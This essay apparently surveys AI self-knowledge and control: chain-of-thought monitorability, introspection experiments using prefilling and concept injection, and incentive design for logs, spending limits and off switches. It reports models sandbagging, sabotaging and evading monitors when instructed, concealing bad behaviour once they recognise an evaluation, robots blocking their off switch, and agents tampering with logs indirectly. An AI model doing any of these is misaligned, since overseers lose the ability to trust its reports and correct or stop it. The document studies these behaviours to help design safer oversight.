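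When OpenAI's researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and concluded that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that a chain of thought is harder to control when the model needs it to get the answer right.

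Most of this evidence comes from tests in which researchers told Astra what to do. But Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when it merely learned that its chain of thought was being monitored. This is closer to the test that Kenton and colleagues propose, because the likely effect of writing something down had changed. The result isn't conclusive, since a model might treat any mention of monitoring as a hint to be brief.

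Later OpenAI research by Pachocki and colleagues, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), reports that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its chain of thought, as can training on text written by other models. The earlier study had found that control fell steeply during reinforcement learning, most clearly in one small model trained on mathematics. The effect therefore seems to depend on the model or on what the training rewards. Control is trending upwards among OpenAI's own models. In November, the company said that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring in some tests (Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

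### How people tell what they meant to do

When GPT-5.2 noticed that it had written "XOR", it may simply have read the word in its own text and remembered the rule, as any other reader could have done. It is harder to say whether a model can tell that it *meant* to write a word. People can usually do this for their own words and movements. Psychologists call the feeling of having done something oneself the sense of agency.

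The leading explanation is the comparator model, which Chris Frith, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and Daniel Wolpert developed around 2000 from research on how the brain controls movement. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also uses a copy of that command to predict the sensations the movement will produce, then compares the prediction with the actual sensations. If they match, the movement feels like one's own, and if they don't, it feels as though something else caused it.

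This would explain why the world seems to jump when you press gently on the side of your eye, but not when you look from left to right, although the image moves across the retina both times. The finger moves the eye without the usual command to the eye muscles, so there is no prediction to cancel the change. It would also explain why people can't easily tickle themselves. In one experiment, people stroked their own palms using a robot, and the touch felt more ticklish when the robot delayed it by a fraction of a second.

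Accurately predicting an event isn't enough to make a person feel that they caused it. A woman who knows the timetable can predict when her train will arrive without feeling that she drove it. In the comparator model, the prediction has to come from the person's own command. That distinction is hard to apply to a language model, which learns to predict the next token of any text, whoever wrote it. When the model is writing, its prediction also sets the probabilities from which the next token is randomly drawn. If the draw picks an unlikely word, a comparator would classify the word as foreign, even though the model wrote it without interference.

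People also make mistakes about what they meant to do. In "Apparent Mental Causation" (1999), Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley had each participant share a computer mouse with a person secretly working for the experimenters. Together they moved a cursor over a picture full of small objects, stopping about every half minute, while the participant heard words through headphones. On some trials, the other person forced the cursor to stop on an object, such as a swan, and the participant heard "swan" before or after the stop. Participants rated the stop as more intended if they heard the word one or five seconds before it than if they heard the word thirty seconds before or one second after.

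Wegner concluded that people infer that they willed an action when a thought that fits the action comes shortly before it and there is no other obvious cause. The experiment supports the claim that people sometimes make this inference, but it doesn't show that they always do, or that intentions never cause actions. The participants had a hand on the mouse too, so they could reasonably be unsure who had stopped it.

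### When an intention begins

Another dispute is over which brain activity counts as an intention. In 1983, Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it while watching a dot move quickly around a clock face. Afterwards, participants reported where the dot had been when they first felt the urge to move. On average, they placed the urge about a fifth of a second before the movement, but a slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain, called the readiness potential, had begun about half a second before it. Libet inferred that the brain had started the action before the person was aware of wanting it, and that consciousness could at most veto it.

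Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed a different explanation in 2012. They suggested that activity in the brain drifts up and down by chance, and that when someone has no particular reason to move at one moment rather than another, the movement happens when this activity crosses a threshold. In each short interval Δt, the activity *x* changes by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + random noise

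Here *I* is a weak, steady push towards moving, and *k* is the rate at which the activity leaks away. If *I* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.5, without noise *x* would settle at 0.2, where the push and the leak balance. If the threshold is 0.3, the person will move only when noise raises *x* above it, which will happen sooner or later.

Researchers measure the readiness potential by lining up many movements and averaging the activity that led up to each one. The average is bound to rise, because every movement came when the activity had just reached a high level. In the same way, measurements of a river taken only in the hours before floods would always show the water rising. On this view, the decision comes when the activity crosses the threshold, not when it starts to rise, and that may be close to the time that people report.

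Schurger and colleagues tested their idea by playing clicks at random times and asking people to move as quickly as possible when they heard one. The fastest responses came when the activity already happened to be high, as the model predicts. This weakens Libet's argument considerably, though it doesn't show exactly when a decision is made. Also, neither experiment involved a choice that anyone had a reason to make. The dispute suggests that in machines, too, a state that precedes an action and helps predict it may not be an intention to perform it.

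### A word the model did not choose

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey tested whether Claude models distinguish words they meant to write from words that someone else put in their answers. The experiment uses prefilling, which lets a user write part of the model's reply. The model then continues as if it had written those words itself. People sometimes use prefilling to get round a model's refusals, so it is useful for a model to notice it.

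Lindsey showed the model a sentence and told it to say immediately what word came to mind, but he filled in a random word himself as the answer, such as "bread". He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The model usually answered that it was an accident.

In other trials, he kept the text of the conversation the same but added the concept vector for bread to the model's activations while it processed the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 then disowned the word less often. It sometimes claimed it had meant to say "bread" and invented a reason why the sentence had made it think of bread.

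To measure the effect, Lindsey used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a forced word, and another model judged whether each reply disowned the word. He included several controls:

- With no injection, the model usually called the word an accident.
- When he injected a different, randomly chosen concept into the same sentence, the effect did not appear, so it wasn't due merely to interference with the activations.
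- When he injected the matching concept after the forced word, while the model was reading the question about whether it had meant to say it, the effect did not appear either.
- He also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, to make sure that the injection hadn't simply overwritten what it had read.

The effect was strongest at a layer slightly more than halfway through the network. The layer that worked best in Lindsey's other experiments on detecting injected concepts, about two-thirds of the way through, had no effect. He infers that models use different mechanisms for reporting a concept and for checking whether their words match an earlier state. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects, and many of the other Claude models showed smaller ones. The comparison used the best layer and injection strength for each model, which tends to make the results look stronger.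 Lindsey also warns that the results may depend on the wording of the prompt.

The timing matches what Wegner and Wheatley found in people, who were more likely to feel they had meant an event if a matching cue came just before it, but not if the cue came afterwards. The model's mechanism might also resemble a comparator. Lindsey suggests that part of the attention mechanism compares the word in the answer with what the model's earlier activations prepared it to say.

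### An earlier intention or a plausible story

One reading of the result is that the model consults a record of what it had intended to say. The text was identical in every condition, so the model can't have been judging from the text alone. The injection could work only if the model used its earlier activations.

The other reading is that the model finds a trace of "bread" in those activations and makes up an explanation to fit. It certainly made up the reasons it gave, since the experimenter had chosen the word. But it may still have consulted its earlier state, just as a man can correctly remember that he meant to insult his brother but be wrong about why.

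These readings are compatible, because a model could consult its earlier state and then infer from it that the word was its own. Sarah Paul thinks people do something similar when they infer what they are about to do from an intention they are aware of. The earlier state could be an intention to say "bread" or just a thought about bread, and the concept vector doesn't settle which. Lindsey recorded the vector when the model was about to start talking about bread, so it may contain a plan to speak as well as the topic. And since the instruction was to say whatever word came to mind, having bread in mind was nearly the same as intending to say it.

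An experimenter could test whether the model tracks what it intended to say or only checks whether it was thinking of the word. She would ask the model to think of a word that fits the sentence but say a different one, then inject the concept of bread and force the answer "bread". If the model tracks what it intended to say, it should call the answer an accident, because it was told not to say the word it was thinking of. If it only checks whether it was thinking of the word, it should still claim that it meant to say "bread".

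An experimenter could also use a plan the model formed itself. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, its J-space can contain the rhyme before Claude reaches the end of the line. The experimenter could wait until the model had planned to end on "fight", force it to write "light" instead, and ask which word it had meant. Both words rhyme and could make sense, so the model would have trouble inferring the answer from the text. A correct answer would be better evidence of access to an intention than any result with an injected concept, because the intention would be real.

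### Doubts about concept injection

Injecting a concept is an artificial intervention, and its effects may look like self-knowledge. *Introspection or entropy?* makes this objection to Lindsey's other well-known experiment, in which he asked models whether they detected an injected thought. It reports tests on 14 open-weight models from five families, with 50 concepts at seven layers and five strengths.

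The first test compared the question about injected thoughts with questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" Injecting a concept pushed the models towards "yes" on both kinds of question. On average across the models, the two pushes were about equal, although in some models one or the other was much stronger. The injection seems to make models less sure of whatever they would have answered, and a model that is less sure of "no" is more likely to say "yes". Once it has said "yes", the injected concept is still active and makes its name a likely next word.

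Lindsey had checked for something like this and found that injections did not make Claude answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. *Introspection or entropy?* replies that counting answers can miss a shift towards "yes". If an injection adds 4 to the log-odds of "yes" and they started at −3, the probability of "yes" rises from about 5% to 73%. If they started at −10, as they might for a question about a flat Earth, the probability is still only about 0.2% after the injection. Counting answers would reveal the shift only in the first case, even though it is the same size in both.

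In another test, the prompt named a concept and asked whether the model had detected a thought about it. A model that could tell which concept was present should have leaned further towards "yes" when the named concept was the injected one. None of the 14 models showed a statistically significant difference. This is strong evidence that these models cannot identify an injected concept, but weaker evidence about Claude Opus 4.1, which was not among them. In Lindsey's experiments, Opus 4.1 never claimed to detect a thought when he injected nothing.

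The objection is weaker against the experiment with forced words. If injections merely made the model less sure that a word was an accident, a random concept should have worked as well as the matching one. The injection was also applied only during the original sentence, not when the model answered the question. Even *Introspection or entropy?* accepts that some models sometimes use their earlier internal states to decide whether a forced word was theirs. It denies that this is introspection, which in its view requires a model to represent an internal state *as* its own.

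The experiment with forced words may not meet that requirement. The injection makes "bread" fit better with what the model has stored about the sentence. A model could call a word intended or accidental depending on how well it fits, without representing any state as its own. But people may often do much the same. In the comparator model, a movement feels like one's own because it matches a prediction, and the person doesn't have to think about the prediction.

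If Claude does judge by fit, it should mistakenly claim a forced word that is the obvious choice, and disown a word of its own that came from an unlikely random draw. An experimenter could test the second prediction without injecting anything, by letting the model answer freely many times, picking out its least likely answers and asking whether it had meant them.

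## Designing systems by what they can and cannot control

Engineers can choose which functions a machine controls, whereas nobody chose which organs we control. They might let an agent pick its own words and tools while a separate program records everything it does. Some functions are useful only if the system cannot change or stop them. If an agent could edit its own log, the log might leave out what the agent's owners most needed to know, and if it could raise its own spending limit, the limit would not restrict its spending.

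The choice is not all or nothing. People can hold their breath until a reflex takes over, and engineers can divide a machine's functions in much the same way:

| Function | What the system could set | What would run regardless of its aims |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Its own notes on why it did something | A record of every command, on another computer |
| Computing resources | How to divide its allowance between tasks | The size of the allowance |
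| Shutdown | How to save its work after an order to stop | A power cut one minute later |
| Moving a robot arm | The path of the arm | The maximum force |

Computers already have a mechanism that suits this purpose, the clock interrupt, which suspends the running program at set times and starts another. In *Notes on Self-Awareness*, McCarthy (2004) imagines a program that drives a car while a clock interrupt regularly activates a higher-level program, which observes the driving program and can modify it. McCarthy treats this as a form of self-awareness, so he counts both programs as one system, though he admits that the boundary of a computer system is somewhat arbitrary. Depending on where we draw the boundary, the interruption is either an involuntary process in the system or control by something outside it. In both cases the driving program cannot prevent the interruption, which is what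 matters to a designer.

Removing a system's direct control over something may still leave it with indirect control. An agent without permission to edit its log might fill the disk so that logging stops, or persuade an administrator to delete the log. Similarly, the heater in Kalman's example could warm the shed, though only through the hall.

### Being unable to affect something and having no incentive to

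A designer can protect a function by making the system unable to affect it, or by ensuring that the system would gain nothing from affecting it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the second option as the absence of an instrumental control incentive, which is an incentive to influence something as a means to the system's objective.

One of their examples is a system that recommends posts. Its designers want the user to click, but they don't want the system to manipulate her opinions to get more clicks. In the causal graph, an arrow runs from the posts to her clicks, and a second path runs from the posts to her opinions and from there to her clicks. To see how the incentive arises, suppose that the system can show posts about gardening, which leave the user calm, or posts about scandals, which make her angry. Out of ten posts, she clicks on this many:

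| | If she is calm | If she is angry |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening posts | 5 | 3 |
| Scandal posts | 4 | 8 |

Gardening posts will get 5 clicks from a user and scandal posts 8, so a system that maximises clicks will show her scandal posts. To find out whether it has an incentive to influence her mood and opinions, we ask how many clicks the scandal posts would get if her mood and opinions turned out as they would have with gardening posts. She would stay calm and click only 4 times, which is fewer than the 5 clicks from gardening posts. The system therefore has an incentive to influence her, because scandal posts are worth showing only for their effect on her.

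In symbols, there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy and some decision d,

E[U with X as d would have made it] ≠ E[U]

U is the system's utility, here the number of clicks, and E is the expected value given what the system knows when it decides. Everitt and colleagues prove that, with a single decision, a causal graph permits such an incentive if and only if a path runs from the decision through X to the objective. Without such a path, no numbers in the table could create the incentive. A path means that some numbers would create it, but the graph doesn't show whether the actual numbers do or how strong the incentive is.

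Everitt and colleagues remove the path by changing the objective. The system is now rewarded for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. If that model is accurate, it predicts 5 clicks for gardening and 4 for scandals, so the system shows gardening. The system still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks by finding posts the user would like, but making her angry no longer increases its reward.

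The model has to predict what the user would have clicked before the system's posts influenced her. If engineers trained it on people who had already spent weeks reading about scandals, it might predict 8 clicks for scandals, and the system would show scandals again. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw only that post.

The redesigned system can still change the user's opinions, since its posts affect her as much as before. Nothing a recommender shows its users can change what they thought before they arrived, though it might do better if it could choose those original opinions.

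A designer can protect a log by denying an agent access to it or by removing the agent's incentive to change it, and these protections fail in different ways. If an agent earns more when its log shows no errors, only the lack of access stops it from changing the log, so one mistaken permission would be enough. An agent with access but no incentive might still overwrite the log by accident while tidying a folder. The designer may also have missed an incentive, perhaps because deleting the log would free disk space that the agent needs. Using both protections is therefore safer.

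An incentive to control something is also different from an intention. The delivery van in the earlier example does not intend the noise it makes, but it has an incentive to control the noise because its trip would be worth 7 instead of 6 if it could drive silently. Ward and colleagues explain that intention concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, while the incentive concerns whether controlling a variable would make a difference to an agent that was already doing the best it could. A designer can rule out both by cutting every path that runs from the decision through the variable to the objective.

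### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of an environment "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. People's political beliefs may be delicate, because ranking them could be unethical. The machinery that issues a system's rewards may also be delicate, because a system that tampered with it might never receive the penalty a designer had set for tampering.

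Their solution is to train the agent on only part of what its actions achieve. It gets credit for effects on the reward, except for those that pass through the delicate part of the environment. Roughly, the training scores an action *a* as

U(*a*, with *Z* as *ā* would have left it)

where *Z* is the delicate part and *ā* is some default action. This turns the test for intention by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner into a training method, because holding an effect fixed during training leaves the agent no reason to act for its sake.

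In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is blocking the short way, which runs beside a river. An ordinary agent will push her into the river and take the short way. A path-specific objective scores every plan as if she stayed where she was. This gives the short way a reward of 0 even if the agent pushes her, so the agent takes the long way.

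But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent will take the short way, because it is now clear. Farquhar and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the agent can still respond to changes it had no incentive to cause, but the agent also has no incentive to pull her out.

The same method could keep a robot from interfering with its own off switch. In a simple example, a robot gets a reward of 10 for delivering coffee, but there is a 50% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. The robot can block the switch, which reduces its reward by 1. With an ordinary objective, the expected reward is 10 − 1 = 9 if the robot blocks the switch and 0.5 × 10 = 5 if it doesn't, so it blocks the switch. A path-specific objective is calculated as if the chance of being switched off stayed at 50% whatever the robot does. Blocking is then worth only 5 − 1 = 4, so the robot leaves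 the switch alone.

The result depends on what the designer holds fixed. If she fixes only whether somebody presses the switch, the robot still gains by cutting the switch's wire, because a press then won't stop the robot. So she has to fix whether the robot stops. Everitt and colleagues point out that she may also want the robot to react to the switch. They call this a response incentive, which exists when every optimal policy responds to a variable. A robot with the right incentives would stop when someone pressed the switch, but would gain nothing by affecting whether anyone pressed it.

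To apply the method, designers need to know what would have happened to the delicate part by default. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate a policy that they trust. If that is impossible, they suggest using a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or assuming that it stays the same. The redesigned recommender takes the last approach by using a frozen model of the user's preferences.

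### What path-specific objectives leave unprotected

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on simulated recommenders, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked came back more often, and all users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Three versions of the method slowed this drift in tastes, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time, but did not stop it. Tastes changed even when the recommendations were completely random, and they changed faster when the same topics kept appearing, as happens when a recommender predicts well.

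The method therefore protects only things that side effects are unlikely to damage, which Farquhar and colleagues call stable. They compare such things to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but stays shut when used as a mallet. Political beliefs may be stable, since they already withstand influence from many directions. But if the posts a user finds most interesting also happen to radicalise her, an agent that shows her those posts will radicalise her even without trying to. Finding an innocent action that damages something shows that it is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove that something is stable.

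In practice, designers also have to draw the right causal graph and observe the delicate part, which is hard when that part is someone's beliefs. When effects unfold over several steps, experiments alone cannot measure the path-specific effect, though a simulation can. Deciding what counts as delicate is also an ethical question.

These difficulties are greater for current AI agents than for a recommender. An agent with a web browser and a command line can affect so many things that nobody could draw its complete graph. That is a good reason to protect logs, spending limits and shutdown with ordinary barriers, and to treat removing incentives as a second line of defence.

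### The case for giving a system more control over itself

There are also reasons to extend a system's control rather than restrict it. One follows from List's point that we can hardly explain what people do without mentioning their aims and choices. Similarly, if a machine's aims govern one of its functions, engineers can use those aims to predict how that function will work in untested situations. For example, an assistant that decides how long to check its work should spend longer on a tax return than on a shopping list. Without that control, a programmer would need to write a separate rule for every kind of task.

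This argument works only if the engineers know the aims. It is also weak for simple functions, because a timer that cuts the power after an hour is easier to predict than any agent's decision to stop.

John McCarthy had another reason, which was that a robot needs to know about its own mind to do its job. McCarthy (1995), in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, held that self-consciousness in a program consists in its having certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes. A robot will often have to conclude, for instance, that its memory does not contain the answer to a question, so that it should look elsewhere. In a short article that he called *Todd Moody’s Zombies*, McCarthy (1997) listed what the earlier paper asks of a robot, including that it should:

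- keep a journal of physical and mental events, so that it can refer to its past beliefs and actions
- observe its goals and intentions, and not merely follow them
- observe how it arrived at its beliefs, so that it can revise one when the grounds for it change
- know which goals it can achieve and what choices it has

A robot benefits from knowing what it intends and why it holds its beliefs. If it knows that it intends to take the train, it can stop thinking about where to park. If it remembers that it believes a door is locked because a colleague said so, it can drop the belief when it learns that the colleague meant another door. McCarthy thought that machines could have much greater self-awareness than people, because engineers can let a program read any part of its own memory.

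Nearly all of this is monitoring, but McCarthy also wanted robots to perform mental actions, such as adopting an intention, dropping one or postponing a goal. His example of postponement is colouring a map with four colours so that neighbouring states always differ. California has only three neighbours, so a program can leave it until last, because a colour will always be free for it. With California set aside, Arizona has only three neighbours left, so it can wait too. Continuing in this way, the program can colour the whole United States without undoing a choice. In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, a 1995 review, he also counts retrieving something from memory as a mental action.

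A more recent technique, counterfactual reflection training, affects what a model thinks about without giving it direct orders. Gurnee and colleagues describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Developers train a model to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupts it and asks it to reflect, but they do not train it to behave better in the same situations without an interruption. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model thinks with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say should change how it thinks.

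The model's behaviour did improve when nobody interrupted it. Words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" then appeared in its J-space, and most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed these representations. This is good evidence that the representations affected the model's behaviour and were not just a by-product of training. It is weaker evidence that the model had gained control over itself, since the developers chose the principles and put them there. Researchers could test for such control by checking whether the model applies a principle sensibly when another consideration outweighs it, as an honest person does when keeping a surprise party secret.

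### When a system can change the evidence about itself

Internal states are less reliable as evidence about a system if the system can control them. A parent can't rely on a thermometer if a child who wants to stay at home can heat it with a lamp. Developers similarly use models' internal states as evidence about the models. Gurnee and colleagues found "secretly" and "trick" in the J-space of a model disposed to write malicious code. In other tests, "fake" and "fictional" showed that a model had recognised an evaluation, and removing those representations could bring out bad behaviour that it had otherwise concealed.

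Suppose a model deceives someone in one run out of ten, and a monitor of its activations raises an alarm in 90% of the deceptive runs and 1% of the honest ones. If the model learns to hide the signs in half of the deceptive runs that would have triggered the alarm, the share of deceptive runs the monitor catches falls from 90% to 45%.

| Chance that the model is deceiving someone | If it cannot hide the signs | If it hides half of them |
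|---|---|---|
| When the monitor raises an alarm | 91% | 83% |
| When the monitor stays quiet | 1.1% | 5.8% |

An alarm is still strong evidence, but silence is much less reassuring because the remaining risk is about five times as high. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but a system that aims to look innocent will try to prevent alarms, so its control will usually make silence less reliable as evidence to a greater degree than it does alarms.

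The problem depends on incentive as well as ability. A child who wants to go to school won't hold the thermometer against the lamp to fake a fever. Developers can create the incentive themselves. If they penalise a model in training whenever "trick" appears in its J-space, its reward depends on its activations through the reading, and the model may learn to represent tricks in a way that the monitor misses. OpenAI's commitment not to train its models' chains of thought directly to look a certain way is an attempt to avoid creating this incentive. Readings can also affect training through developers' decisions. Developers who keep retraining a model until its readings look good will tend to end up with a model that has good readings, whether or not it behaves well.

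Counterfactual reflection training has a similar side effect. After developers train a model in a way that puts "honest" into its J-space, an auditor who finds the word there can infer less from it about how the model will behave.

Signals that a system can control can still be informative. People have full control over what they say, but we still learn from them when they have no reason to lie. Sometimes a signal is informative because it is controlled. A doctor who asks an injured patient to squeeze her hand learns from the squeeze because it isn't a reflex.

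Designers can let a robot read its journal without letting it overwrite old entries, but no permission setting can protect a model's activations in this way, because the model computes with the same numbers that the monitor reads. How far developers can trust these readings therefore depends on how well models can control their activations and whether they have anything to gain by doing so. So far, models don't seem to control them very well when they have only a score to guide them. Developers can measure this control by telling a model to fool the monitor, and they can limit the incentive by keeping some readings out of training and using them only as a check.

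### What the four views recommend

Designers who accept List's view should make a system's aims easy to find, as Voyager's written goals are, and let those aims govern functions too complicated for fixed rules. Functions that should not depend on the system's aims should be simple enough to explain without mentioning aims, as a thermostat is.

In Jaeger's view, current machines have no ends of their own that a shutdown could frustrate, and the obvious precaution is not to give them any. That precaution makes sense for the kind of machine Candia-Rivera proposes, which would put its own stability first, because being switched off might count as the greatest instability. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though they had no needs of their own. Verschure wants machines to have needs but would prevent them from rewriting the basic limits on those needs.

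Responsiveness to reasons is valuable in an assistant that deletes files, but it could be dangerous in an off switch. If a machine stops only when it sees good reason to, a clever argument might keep it running. But a switch that ignores all reasons would stop a surgical robot even in the middle of a cut. One compromise is to let the robot decide how to withdraw its instruments, but cut the power after a fixed time whatever it has decided.

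Kenton's view suggests that designers should ask what a system would gain if a log entry, a limit or a reading were different, and remove those gains where they can.

The four views suggest much the same test for a function that should run by itself. A designer can change the system's goal, one of its needs, the reasons it has or the consequences of the function, and check that the function still works the same way. To test a log, she might tell the agent that passing an evaluation depends on the log's entries. The agent may behave differently once it knows this, so the entries may well change, but they should still match what it did.
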